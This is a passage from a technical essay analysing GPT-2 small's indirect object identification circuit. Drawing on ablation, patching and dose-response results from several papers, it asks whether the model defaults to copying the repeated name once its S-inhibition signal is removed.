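Wang and colleagues don't report this average, and it is an extrapolation because none of their datasets has a neutral position signal. The two signals affect the answer through attention weights, which don't vary linearly with the query. The preference under a neutral position signal could therefore differ from the average of the preferences under two opposite position signals.

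Even so, 0.28 is very close to the 0.24 left after ablating the S-inhibition heads in the isolated circuit. The patching experiments used the intact model, so they aren't limited to the circuit as the ablation is. They also keep the part of the heads' output that is common to all prompts with a repeated name, which ablation with three-name prompts removes. Two rather different calculations therefore both give the model a slight preference for "Mary".

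A standing preference for the repeated name would have lowered all six values and made the constant negative. It would also have made the model prefer "John" under two inverted signals more strongly than it normally prefers "Mary". Instead, the preference for "John" was weaker, at 3.16 compared with 3.55 for "Mary", so the model follows the signal slightly less when it points to the repeated name.

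### Why an inverted signal doesn't reveal a default

In a sentence with two names, a signal that turns the name movers away from "Mary" leaves "John" as the obvious name to copy. A model would switch to "John" whether it favoured repeated names by default, had no preference, or even slightly favoured names that occur once. The reversal therefore doesn't show which default GPT-2 small has.

In the fourth row, the patched model does the ordinary task correctly but with the wrong input. The S-inhibition output that causes the reversal comes from another prompt, where it would have led to the right answer.

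Inversion replaces the normal inhibition signal with an opposite one, so the result of −3.16 reflects more than the signal's removal. On the scale of the fit, the normal signal is 1, complete removal is 0 and inversion is −1. The fall from 3.55 to −3.16 therefore has two parts of similar size. Losing the normal signal lowers the value to about 0.28, and the opposite signal lowers it by another 3.44.

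### Scaling the signal by hand

Merullo and colleagues deleted components of the S-inhibition heads. They also replaced a head's output with a vector they chose, which let them set the signal to any value, including values it doesn't take on real prompts.

One experiment replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with different multiples of the vector for its key component, using 200 prompts, half with IO first and half with S1 first. The inserted vector came from the model's weights, so it contained no information about which names were in the prompt or which one was repeated.

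Lowering the multiple moved head 9.9's attention away from the first name, and raising it moved attention away from the second. Lowering it therefore helped the model avoid the repeated name when that name came first, but made the model attend more to the repeated name when it came second. Neither components from randomly chosen heads nor other components of the same heads had this effect.

The edit moved attention towards S in only one of the two name orders, and changing the edit's sign switched which order that was. If the edit had uncovered a general tendency to copy repeated names, attention should have moved towards S in both orders. This is good evidence that the signal selects a position and has no built-in connection to repetition.

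Merullo and colleagues got a similar result one step earlier in the circuit. Duplicate token head 3.0 influences the S-inhibition heads mainly through two components. Adding or removing these components' output at the first mention of either name, just before the S-inhibition heads run, changed which name head 9.9 attended to less. This duplicate signal caused the model to attend less to a name, and the researchers could add it to a name that occurred only once.

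The signal also works in sentences without a giver and a receiver. In a "laundry list" task, the prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one, and the model has to name the missing one. Merullo and colleagues could direct head 9.9 to a chosen object by setting three components of the S-inhibition heads together. When they chose the setting based on the position of the correct answer, accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. The control became unreliable with about ten objects or more.

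### Flipping a single direction

Attention results don't establish what the model answers. To measure that, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* uses the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD), defined for each prompt as

$$\text{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{LD_{\text{patched}}}{LD_{\text{original}}}.$$

No change gives 0%, complete indifference gives 100%, and a reversal gives more than 100%.

The experiments patch between prompts with the same names in opposite order in the opening clause, which inverts the position signal and keeps the token signal. The patches change the residual stream at END after layer 8, when the S-inhibition heads have written their output but the name movers haven't read it. Some patches replace the whole stream, while others change only its value along a single direction.

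*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* finds two such directions. One comes from distributed alignment search, an optimisation method that looks for the direction whose patch has the largest intended effect on the answer. The other, calculated from the gradient of the name movers' attention scores, is the direction that most strongly shifts their attention between the two names. The table also includes Merullo and colleagues' patch of the components that carry the inhibition signal. The last column converts each mean FLDD to an approximate logit difference, assuming the original difference was 3.5.

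| What the patch changes | Mean FLDD | Predictions flipped to S | Approximate logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% | −0.8 |
| Direction found by optimisation | 140.7% | 74.8% | −1.4 |
| Direction from the attention gradient | 111.5% | 45.1% | −0.4 |
| Inhibition components (Merullo and colleagues) | 97.5% | 35% | 0.1 |

The closest match among Wang and colleagues' six datasets is the one that inverts only the position signal. Its logit difference of −0.99 corresponds to an FLDD of about 128%, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream. In both experiments, which used different code and prompts, reversing the position signal alone produced a moderate preference for the repeated name.

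Changing one direction out of 768 can reverse the preference even more strongly than replacing the whole stream. The whole-stream patch gives END a state that the model produces on another prompt. The single-direction patch creates a mixture of two states, and researchers optimised the direction for its effect on the answer. The 74.8% result is therefore better evidence of how far researchers can push GPT-2 small towards "John" than of how the model responds to any natural signal.

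A mean FLDD above 100% doesn't guarantee that "John" gets the higher logit on most prompts. The attention-gradient direction exceeds 100% but flips only 45.1% of predictions. Because the mean FLDD is an average of ratios, a prompt with a small initial logit difference can strongly affect it.

The result for the inhibition components resembles the indifference left by an ablation but probably has a different cause. The patch inserts an opposite position signal through some components and leaves the rest of the heads' output unchanged. The inserted and remaining signals could roughly cancel, giving a mean near zero even though plenty of information about which name to avoid is still present.

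#### When a patch uses a pathway the model doesn't

A single-direction patch can also change the answer through a part of the model that normally plays no role in the task. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* illustrates this with a tiny network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values and then into an output $y$:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

Here $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The value $h_2$ could affect the output, but it is always zero. Only $h_3$ does any work. Now suppose that we patch along the direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, using another input $x'$. The hidden values become

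$$\left(\frac{x + x'}{2},\ \frac{x' - x}{2},\ x\right),$$

and the output is $(x' - x) + x = x'$. The patch has produced exactly the answer for the other input, as if it had found where the network stores $x$. But it left $h_3$ alone and worked by switching on $h_2$, which the network never uses.

In GPT-2 small, patching along a direction found by optimisation in the layer 8 MLP gives a fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) of 46.7%. Replacing the MLP's entire activation gives −8%, which means the preference for "Mary" increases slightly. When the patch leaves out the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the FLDD falls to 13.5%.

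The optimised direction in the residual stream passes the equivalent test, with an FLDD of 127.5% after removing the part that the name movers' queries can't read. It is also similar to the attention gradient (cosine similarity 0.78), and the S-inhibition heads write to it. It therefore reverses the model's preference through the circuit's normal route from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. However, the patch still adds a signal to avoid "Mary", so the reversal isn't evidence that the model prefers the repeated name by default.

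#### Whether one direction holds the whole signal

An edit to a fixed set of components could also miss part of the signal. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split each attention score in GPT-2 small into 64 terms and kept those that accounted for the score. They usually needed 20 or fewer, and often only two or three. Which terms mattered depended on the prompt, whereas Merullo and colleagues chose one or two components per head from the weights. A fixed choice may therefore capture the signal poorly on some prompts, which could partly explain why Merullo and colleagues' patch stops at 97.5%.

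Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, tested how concentrated such information is. Their method divides the residual stream into perpendicular subspaces using only the model's activations, so it does not choose directions for their effect on the answer. They then patched one subspace at a time and measured how unequal the effects were with a Gini coefficient, which is higher when fewer subspaces account for the effect. In four tests based on the IOI circuit, the coefficients were 0.89, 0.71, 0.63 and 0.50, compared with 0.32 to 0.36 for a random division.

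The information the circuit uses tends to sit in a few subspaces, but not always in one. If the model still answered "Mary" after a single direction was deleted, that would be weak evidence that the signal doesn't matter. The same caution applies when a deletion leaves the logit difference near zero, since a small remaining signal could determine its sign.

### Knocking out the MLPs

The MLP experiments are the only ones in this group that reverse the preference without inserting a signal against "Mary". Wang and colleagues mean-ablated each of the 12 MLPs in turn, using averages from three-name prompts. Ablating the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference. None of the others had much effect individually, but ablating all 11 of them together gave a logit difference of −1.1, or odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of the repeated name. They describe the effect of ablating the first MLP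 alone as similar.

This result deserves more weight than a reversal from patching. The three-name averages contain nothing that points to S, and the names in the dataset are random, so a bias towards common names such as "John" should average out. Something in the damaged model still distinguishes the two roles and favours the repeated name. A default tendency to copy names in proportion to how often they occur in the prompt would explain this.

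The knockouts damage far more than the S-inhibition signal. Mean ablation makes the first MLP's output at a name's position the same for every name in a given template, so later heads receive names in an unfamiliar form. Wang and colleagues tested copying on names taken from the residual stream after the first MLP, so we don't know how well the name movers copy without that MLP's contribution. Removing the other 11 MLPs leaves the names' early representation intact, but from the second layer on, only the attention heads can then respond to the prompt.

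At least two other explanations would produce a negative value. One is that the knockout changes how later heads respond to the inhibition signal. Duplicate token heads 0.1 and 0.10 run before the first MLP, so they can still mark S2 as a repeat after either knockout, and later heads might then attend to the repeated name instead of avoiding it. If so, removing the signal completely would eliminate the model's preference for "John".

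The negative name movers could also cause a reversal without any head copying "John". They normally lower the logit of "Mary", while the name movers raise it by more. If the knockouts weakened the name movers but left the negative name movers working, the logit of "Mary" could fall below that of "John". The logit difference would then be negative, even though the probability of "John" might not have risen.

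Wang and colleagues do not report the probability of S after these knockouts or separate results for the two name orders, and they leave a closer study of the MLPs to future work. Measuring how much each head adds to the logits of "Mary" and "John" after the knockout would help to distinguish the explanations. The −1.1 would be evidence for a copying rule if heads with direct access to both mentions of "John" were adding to that name's logit without help from the S-inhibition heads. Without that measurement, the −1.1 shows only that the model is too badly damaged to do the task and favours the wrong name for an unknown reason.

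## Removing the name mover heads

Wang and colleagues mean-ablated name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together, the three heads that contribute most to the answer "Mary" in GPT-2 small. The logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4. The odds still strongly favored "Mary", at 29 to 1 instead of 35 to 1.

This ablation removes the main heads that act on the S-inhibition heads' signals but keeps the signals themselves, which are lost when the S-inhibition heads are removed. The S-inhibition heads still write their position and token signals at END, and any later head that reads them can still shift its attention away from "John".

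The experiment could therefore support a repeated-name default, but it can't rule one out. If the model answered "John" here, that would be strong evidence that some heads copy the repeated name despite the signal to avoid it. But a model that still answers "Mary" could also have such a default, with the signal overriding it. We can still learn whether any of the remaining heads copy "John", and whether they ever outweigh the heads that copy "Mary".

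### What the backup heads copy

The 5% result surprised Wang and colleagues, so they looked for the heads responsible. With the name movers knocked out, they again used path patching to measure each head's direct effect on the logits. Heads that had previously helped "Mary" only slightly now contributed most. Some of these were S-inhibition heads. Of the rest, eight had an effect on the logit difference of more than 2%, and Wang and colleagues called these backup name movers. They describe the cut-off as arbitrary and say that the exact choice of heads makes little difference to the circuit.

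The eight heads don't all copy the same name.

| Backup heads | Where they attend from END | What they write |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Mainly IO, like the name movers | IO |
| 10.2, 11.9 | IO and S1 about equally | Both names |
| 11.2 | S1 more than IO | Mainly S |
| 9.7 | S2 | Unclear |

According to the paper's main text, head 9.7 seems to track the subjects of clauses and copy them, which here means copying "John". According to the appendix, it attends to S2 and "writes negatively". This could mean that it lowers the logit of "John", which would help "Mary", or that it lowers the logit difference, which would agree with the main text.

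Up to four heads write "John" to some extent, and one or two favour it. If GPT-2 small had a hidden tendency to copy the repeated name, these heads would be obvious candidates for its source.

However, Wang and colleagues recorded this behaviour before the knockout, while the name movers were still writing "Mary". A backup head may attend to different names once they stop. *Copy Suppression* gives a reason to expect this, based on a calculation from the model's weights alone. For each of 141 names, it takes a name mover's output when copying that name and ranks how much attention a later head would then give the same name, compared with the other 140. A median rank of 1 means that the later head gives the copied name the most attention, and a median rank of 141 means that it gives that name the least.

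Head 11.2 has a median rank of 141 with each of the three name movers. Heads 10.2 and 10.10 have median ranks of at least 136 with both 9.6 and 9.9. Head 11.9 is less consistent, with a rank of 39 for one of these two name movers and 106 for the other.

This suggests an explanation for head 11.2's apparent preference for "John". In the intact model, the name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream, and head 11.2 responds by attending less to "Mary", which leaves "John" as the obvious name to attend to. If so, the head's preference for S1 is a side effect of the name movers' output, and its attention should shift towards "Mary" when the name movers are removed.

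### Removing the backup heads as well

Wang and colleagues also removed the heads one after another from the isolated circuit. The rows below follow the order implied by their figures, with each removal starting from the value the previous one left. The first removal starts from 2.62, the lower of the two inconsistent baselines for the circuit.

| Next head removed | Mean logit difference after removal | Change |
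|---|---|---|
| None | 2.62 | |
| 9.9 (name mover) | 2.26 | −0.36 |
| 10.0 (name mover) | 1.91 | −0.35 |
| 9.6 (name mover) | 2.11 | +0.20 |
| 10.10 (backup) | 1.88 | −0.23 |
| 10.6 (backup) | 1.65 | −0.23 |
| 10.2 (backup) | 1.49 | −0.16 |
| 10.1 (backup) | 1.37 | −0.12 |
| 11.2 (backup) | 0.95 | −0.42 |
| 9.7 (backup) | 0.81 | −0.14 |

The circuit's output favours "Mary" at every step. With all three name movers and six of the eight backups removed, the odds are still about 2.2 to 1 for "Mary". Under the definitions used here, this is a large shift rather than a reversal.

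Removing head 11.2 lowers the logit difference by 0.42, more than removing any other head in the table. If the head mainly wrote "John", removing it should have raised the difference. So by that stage head 11.2 was raising the logit of "Mary" relative to "John", as the weights calculation predicts. Removing head 9.7 also lowers the difference, which fits the reading that this head lowers the logit of "John".

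Heads 10.2 and 11.9 write both names, and they don't favour "John" either. Removing 10.2 weakens the preference for "Mary" by 0.16. Wang and colleagues tested 11.9 separately by removing every name mover and both negative name movers, which left a logit difference of 0.41. Putting back either 9.0 or 11.9 raised it to 0.45. The row is labelled only "all name movers and negative heads", but the same final value appears for backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, so the removed set almost certainly includes all eight backups.

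None of the heads that seem to write "John" dominates in these experiments. Even with all 13 heads in the three name-writing classes removed, the circuit favours "Mary" at odds of 1.5 to 1. The S-inhibition heads are the most likely source of this remaining preference, since they had a direct positive effect on the logit difference after the knockout. They attend to S2, and *Copy Suppression* classifies head 8.10 as one of GPT-2 small's negative heads, so some of them may lower the logit of "John" directly as well as steering other heads away from it.

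#### The intact model and the circuit disagree about the size of the drop

Removing the three name movers lowers the circuit's score by 19%, from 2.62 to 2.11. The headline figure of 5% probably comes from the full model. Wang and colleagues write that "the circuit still worked", but they found the backups by path patching on the whole network, where heads outside the circuit can also compensate.

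On that reading, the scores without name movers are about 3.4 for the full model and 2.1 for the circuit. This gap of 1.3 is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the two scores stay close when any one class of heads is removed. The difference in baselines may explain part of the gap. Both scores are far above zero.

If the 5% result comes from the full model, it is better evidence than the circuit figures about whether any head outside the 26 copies "John". Any such head would have been active in that test, and "Mary" still scored well above "John". But the backups would have been active too, and the paper gives no full-model figure with both the name movers and the backups removed.

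Backup heads are also easy to miss without an ablation. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads, and its score came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than their main circuit's did. When they removed classes of heads from both the small circuit and the full model, the full model did much better because it had heads that compensate.

### Copy suppression in head 10.7

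The backup name movers account for only part of the recovery. Much of the rest comes from the negative name movers, which normally lower the logit of "Mary" and largely stop doing so when the name movers are removed.

*Copy Suppression* explains this behaviour in head 10.7 as a three-step process. Suppose the text so far is "All's fair in love and". Earlier components predict "love", which has already appeared. Head 10.7 responds by attending to the earlier "love". It then lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for words such as "war".

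The head's weights provide evidence for both the attention step and the suppression step. For 95.72% of the tokens in the vocabulary, predicting the token makes the head attend more to an earlier copy of it than to any other token. When the head attends to a token, in 84.70% of cases that token is among the ten whose logits fall most.

*Copy Suppression* also tested the account on ordinary text by deleting everything head 10.7 does except these two steps. The reduced head kept 76.9% of the original head's effect on the model's predictions, measured by how far the probabilities moved. The explanation therefore covers most of what this head does in general, not only in name completion, but it doesn't predict exactly when the suppression occurs or how strong it is.

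On the name task, the earlier components are the name movers. They predict "Mary", and head 10.7 then attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the answer. If we ablate the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" weakens, and so does head 10.7's suppression of it. The logit difference loses the name movers' contribution but regains much of what head 10.7 had subtracted. Measuring only the total change in logit difference would therefore underestimate how much the name movers contribute.

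#### How much of the recovery this explains

To divide this recovery, or self-repair, among the components, *Copy Suppression* measured the direct contribution of each component $c$ to the logit difference before the ablation, $x_c$, and after it, $y_c$. The component's share of the self-repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)},$$

where the sum covers everything downstream of the name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39%. The text describes this as an ablation of all three name movers, but the caption of the plot mentions only the two in layer 9, and head 10.0 is one of the heads plotted as responding. The 39% therefore probably describes the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 alone.

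*Copy Suppression* also tested the negative heads without the name movers' input. It replaced that input with its value on three-name prompts and compared each negative head's attention to IO and to S1. The average difference was 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. When no particular name is predicted, the heads attend to "Mary" and the first "John" about equally. Suppressing both names by the same amount leaves the logit difference unchanged.

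In Wang and colleagues' knockout, head 10.7 even ended up helping "Mary" slightly. Attention to the second "John", which the attention comparison leaves out, may be the reason. A head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, and that attends somewhat to all three name mentions, would lower "John" more than "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. This is the counting argument for a repeated-name default with the sign reversed, but nobody has measured whether it happens here.

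The circuit ablations also show that the negative heads' effect reverses when the name movers are removed. In the complete circuit, the negative heads suppress "Mary", and removing both raises the logit difference from 2.62 to 4.07. In the last row of the table above, where the difference is 0.81, the only name-writing heads left are the two negative heads and backups 9.0 and 11.9. Removing all four lowers the difference to 0.41. Since 9.0 and 11.9 contribute only about 0.04 each at that point, the negative heads were probably adding about 0.3 in favour of "Mary". They seem to suppress "John" slightly more than "Mary" once the name movers are gone.

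The two negative heads also compensate for each other. Removing only 10.7 raises the circuit's score by 0.65 and removing only 11.10 raises it by 0.51, but removing both raises it by 1.45, more than the two separate increases combined. *Copy Suppression* found the same interaction on ordinary text. When one head suppresses a token, it leaves a weaker prediction for the other to respond to, so removing one makes the other suppress more.

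#### What copy suppression leaves out

Copy suppression can't explain the backup heads, which respond to the name movers in the opposite way. When the name movers copy a name, negative heads attend to it more and lower its logit, while backup heads attend to it less and raise its logit. Removing the name movers therefore favours "Mary" because the negative heads lower its logit less and the backup heads raise it more.

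The account is also incomplete for the negative heads. In its simplest version, head 10.7 detects a prediction of "Mary" from the one direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary". *Copy Suppression* split the name movers' output into parts parallel and perpendicular to this direction, and found that the perpendicular part matters slightly more for head 10.7's attention. For most backup heads, removing the parallel part makes little difference, so something else in the name movers' output controls their attention, but its content is unknown.

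It is also unclear why GPT-2 small has heads that compensate for others. Wang and colleagues suggest dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Copy suppression also occurs in models trained without dropout, so that can't be the whole explanation. *Copy Suppression* offers three speculative alternatives. Negative heads might reduce overconfident predictions, correct for early heads that copy words too readily, or cancel a tendency to repeat the current token that comes from using the same matrix to read and predict tokens. The idea that early heads copy too readily is the closest to a copying default, but it concerns words in general and doesn't imply that the model favors a name mentioned twice over a name mentioned once.

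### Self-repair on ordinary text

A prompt with two names is an unusual setting, and the compensation might be peculiar to it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore measured self-repair on general training text in several models, including GPT-2 small. They ablated one attention head at a time, replacing its output with its output on unrelated text, and compared two changes in the logit of the correct next token:

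$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many late heads showed self-repair in every model family tested, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the rest of the model more than made up for the loss, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. Something similar may explain why removing name mover 9.6 raises the preference for "Mary" from 1.91 to 2.11 in the circuit table. Because the effects of ablation vary so much, the name movers could matter a great deal on some prompts even if the mean drops by only 5%.

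Rushing and Nanda found that part of the self-repair comes from LayerNorm, the normalisation step before the model computes logits, rather than from later heads or neurons. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number $S'$, and whatever remains in the stream has a larger effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

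This mechanism should matter less for the choice between two names, because it multiplies both logits by the same factor, $S/S'$. With a factor of 1.02, a logit of 18 rises by 0.36, but a difference of 3.56 rises by only 0.07. Apart from the fixed bias towards some names, such a factor can't change which name has the higher logit, so LayerNorm alone could neither cause a reversal nor prevent one.

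Another part of the self-repair comes from neurons in the MLPs that work much like head 10.7. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair, but they differed between prompts. In one test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

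Rushing and Nanda also discuss a hypothesis that fits the backup name movers well, in which each layer serves to improve the current guess at the next word. A head that can do a task does it if the stream contains a sign that the task needs doing. This removes the sign, so later heads with the same ability don't repeat the task. If the first head is removed, the sign remains and a later head can do the task instead. In name completion, the S-inhibition signal would be part of that sign. The hypothesis predicts that the backups should copy "Mary" and not simply any name, which is consistent with the circuit ablations.

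### Changing the name movers' output in graded doses

Because self-repair was so noisy, Rushing and Nanda doubted that it had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of it does. In their view, later components constantly oppose an earlier one in proportion to its output, rather than switching on when it fails, and an ablation shows this opposition disappearing along with that output.

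An ablation alone can't separate these possibilities, because it compares only two states, with the head and without it. Ahmad and colleagues varied the name movers' output continuously instead. They took pairs of prompts that differ only in having the two names exchanged throughout, so that "Mary" is the right answer to one and "John" to the other. If a name mover's output is $a$ on the first prompt and $a'$ on the second, they replaced it with

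$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{2}(a' - a).$$

When the dose $\lambda$ is +1, the head has its normal, or clean, output. At −1 it has its output from the other prompt, so a head that would have copied "Mary" now copies "John". At 0 it has the average of these two outputs, which favours neither name. A negative dose therefore patches in the wrong name, and dose 0 is the closest to removing the head.

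They applied the doses to heads 9.6 and 9.9 together, with 300 pairs of prompts at each dose, and measured how ten later heads responded. The third name mover, 10.0, was one of those ten and kept working. To measure a later head's contribution, they replaced its output with its output on the partner prompt, where the name movers had received the corresponding dose, and recorded how far the preference for the right name fell. Between doses of −1 and +1 they fitted a straight line,

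$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $E$ is the head's contribution to the right name and "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dose. A negative slope $\gamma$ means that the head supports the right name less when the name movers support it more.

| Later head | Class | Slope $\gamma$ | Passed the test for a linear response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
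| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Outside the 26-head circuit | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No |

Seven of the ten heads responded linearly, and all seven had negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues call such heads counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, seven times the next largest. Its contribution to the right name rose by 0.886 between the clean dose and dose 0, the relaxation that copy suppression predicts. The lines also matched the results at doses +½ and −½, which the researchers had left out of the fit. Of 40 averages at those doses, only two fell more than two standard errors from the prediction, both for head 10.7.

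Head 11.2, the backup head that favours S1 in the intact model, has the second-steepest slope. As the name movers' output becomes neutral, this head contributes more to the correct name. This agrees with the weights calculation and the circuit ablation, and it means head 11.2 is unlikely to be a hidden source of "John".

The other negative name mover, head 11.10, had a curved response. Ahmad and colleagues traced the curve to head 10.7, which sits between the name movers and head 11.10 and changes along with the name movers. When they also applied the doses to head 10.7, head 11.10 responded almost linearly, with a slope of −0.27.

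Heads 10.1 and 10.6 contribute about as much in this measurement when the name movers work as when they don't, although both resemble name movers and are among Wang and colleagues' backups. Their apparent role as backups may reflect a small contribution that was always there and became visible once the larger ones were gone. However, head 10.0 was still working, so the two heads might have had less to make up for than in the full knockout.

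#### Where mean ablation falls

Any fixed replacement for a head's output corresponds to some dose on each pair of prompts. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for mean ablation and found medians of +0.03 for head 9.6 and 0.00 for head 9.9. On a typical pair, mean ablation therefore leaves the head favouring neither name, as intended. They took the mean over a balanced set of the same two-name prompts. Wang and colleagues' average over three-name prompts should be similarly neutral, but nobody has calculated its doses.

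The doses vary widely between pairs. For head 9.6, 40% fell outside the range from −1 to +1, compared with 8% for head 9.9. Doses this large occur when the head's output barely differs between the two prompts, because even a small distance from the midpoint then counts as a large dose. On such pairs, an ablation can resemble an exaggerated version of the head's normal output or of its opposite. The mean logit difference after an ablation may still be reliable, but the share of prompts on which "John" wins is harder to interpret.

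#### How far the dose results go

Ten heads in one model are a small sample, and the test for a linear response depends on choices in the analysis. The clean dose carries more than a third of the weight in the fit. Without it, two of the later heads stop passing the test and head 8.10 starts to pass, although 8.10 comes before the name movers and can't respond to them. With a different reference for measuring contributions, all ten later heads pass. The doses kept out of the fit lie between doses that were in it, so they show that the response is smooth but don't prove that it is linear. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their law neither describes nor rules out a head that becomes active only after an ablation, and a hidden copier of "John" could be such a head.

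The slopes also describe each head's contribution, not the model's preference between the names, so they don't give a logit difference at dose 0. They support the earlier argument that head 10.7 is unlikely to have turned a preference for "John" into a slight one for "Mary" after the S-inhibition heads were removed. At dose −1 the name movers write "John", and head 10.7's contribution to "Mary" is about 1.8 higher than normal. The head therefore counteracts a preference for "John" as well as one for "Mary", but its response is roughly proportional to what the name movers write. In the intact model it reduces their preference for "Mary" without reversing it, and it should do the same to a preference for "John".

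## Which mechanism copies the repeated name, and whether it is induction

Once GPT-2 small loses its S-inhibition signal, the name movers attend more to the first "John" and probably copy it more. A better explanation than induction is that heads which copy names keep copying them when no signal steers them away from one of the names. This copying is not induction in the strict sense, because an induction head at END would predict "the", "give" or nothing at all, and the induction heads in the circuit help the model answer "Mary". Name copying and induction share some heads, though, and separating them fully would require an ablation that nobody seems to have published.

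### What strict induction predicts at "to"

An induction head responds to the pattern A B … A. At the second A, it attends to B, the token after the first A, and raises the logit of B. At END the current token is "to", so an induction head there could only copy a token that followed an earlier "to".

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the only earlier "to" is followed by "the", so strict induction would raise the logit of "the". That could make both names less likely, but it wouldn't favour "John" over "Mary".

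The same is true of the other templates. The table sorts Wang and colleagues' 15 templates by the token that follows an earlier "to".

| Token after an earlier "to" | Templates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 5 | "went to the store" |
| "give" | 3 | "decided to give it to" |
| "the" and "give" | 1 | "going to the store … wanted to give a drink to" |
| "had" | 1 | "The store Mary and John went to had a drink" |
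| No earlier "to" | 5 | "had a long argument, and afterwards John said to" |

No template has a name in that position, in either name order. In five of them strict induction has nothing to match at all.

Variengien points out in *some common confusion about induction heads* that induction heads can also match more than one token. At END, such a head would need an earlier "drink to", "it to" or "said to", depending on the template. No template has that pair earlier in the prompt, so a longer match doesn't lead to "John" either.

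Strict induction could predict "John" only after a token that had already come immediately before "John". In the example, those tokens are "and" and the comma after "store", but the sentence stops at "to". If it continued to a second comma, an induction head there could reasonably predict "John". After a second "and", the head would predict whichever name came second in the opening clause, which is S in one name order and IO in the other.

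We could still call this induction if we loosened the match, so that "to" counts as similar to any place where a name might follow. Some heads that pass the usual tests for induction do match loosely, such as those Variengien mentions that track corresponding words between a sentence and its translation. But induction is distinctive because the head chooses a token based on the token before it, and a loose match on this prompt loses that feature. If a head attends to "John" because "John" is a name, and not because of the preceding token, it is copying names.

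### What the induction heads do at the second "John"

The circuit contains induction heads, which act at S2. Wang and colleagues found them by path patching each head's output at S2 into the values of the S-inhibition heads. Patching four of the heads significantly lowered the logit difference. Two of these are duplicate token heads, and the other two, 5.5 and 6.9, are induction heads, which attend from S2 to the token after S1.

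In the example, the token after the first "John" is "went", or "and" if the names are in the other order. Neither is a name, so even ordinary induction at S2 would not favour "John". The S-inhibition heads get the position of the first "John" from the induction heads, though Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads encode it.

Heads 5.5 and 6.9, which can help GPT-2 small avoid a repeated name in this task, also behave like induction heads outside it. Wang and colleagues gave the model sequences of 100 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy. Both heads were among the five that attended most strongly to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current one, and among the 20 that contributed most to predicting the next token.

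The other two heads in the class fit the pattern less well. Head 5.8 gives the token after S1 less than 0.1 of its attention, and head 5.9 also attends to tokens before S. Both affect the keys of the S-inhibition heads, not their values. Wang and colleagues suggest that heads 5.8 and 5.9 amplify the position signal.

#### Removing the induction class

Removing all four of these heads lowers the isolated circuit's mean logit difference to 0.97, or odds of 2.6 to 1 for "Mary". If the heads copied "John" into the answer, removing them should have helped "Mary" instead.

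Putting back head 5.5 alone raised the difference to 2.12, and putting back 6.9 alone raised it to 1.46. Wang and colleagues tested the other two heads by removing each from a circuit without the negative name movers. Removing 5.9 lowered that circuit's difference from 4.07 to 3.33, and removing 5.8 instead lowered it to 3.83. All four heads therefore support the correct answer.

This ablation covers only what the heads write at S2. Isolating the circuit already disabled the same heads at END, so the 0.97 can't rule out a second role there. But the path patching from END to the logits, which used the whole model, found large effects only in the last few layers. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are much earlier, so they probably add little directly to either name's logit.

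The order of the layers is another reason to doubt that these heads start copying "John" when the inhibition stops. The S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, and information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so removing them can't change what heads in layers 5 and 6 write. If "John" gains from the removal, the heads responsible for the change must come after the S-inhibition heads, although they could still be reading something the induction heads wrote.

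### Name copying without inhibition

The rival account is that the name movers keep copying the names they attend to, and "John" gets a larger share of that attention without the S-inhibition signal. This account doesn't require the model to match earlier tokens.

A simple formula shows when this would produce a preference for "John". Let $a_{\text{IO}}$, $a_{\text{S1}}$ and $a_{\text{S2}}$ be a head's attention to the three name mentions, and let $c$ be the amount by which one unit of attention raises the logit of the copied name. The head's contribution to the logit difference is then

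$$c\,(a_{\text{IO}} - a_{\text{S1}} - a_{\text{S2}}).$$

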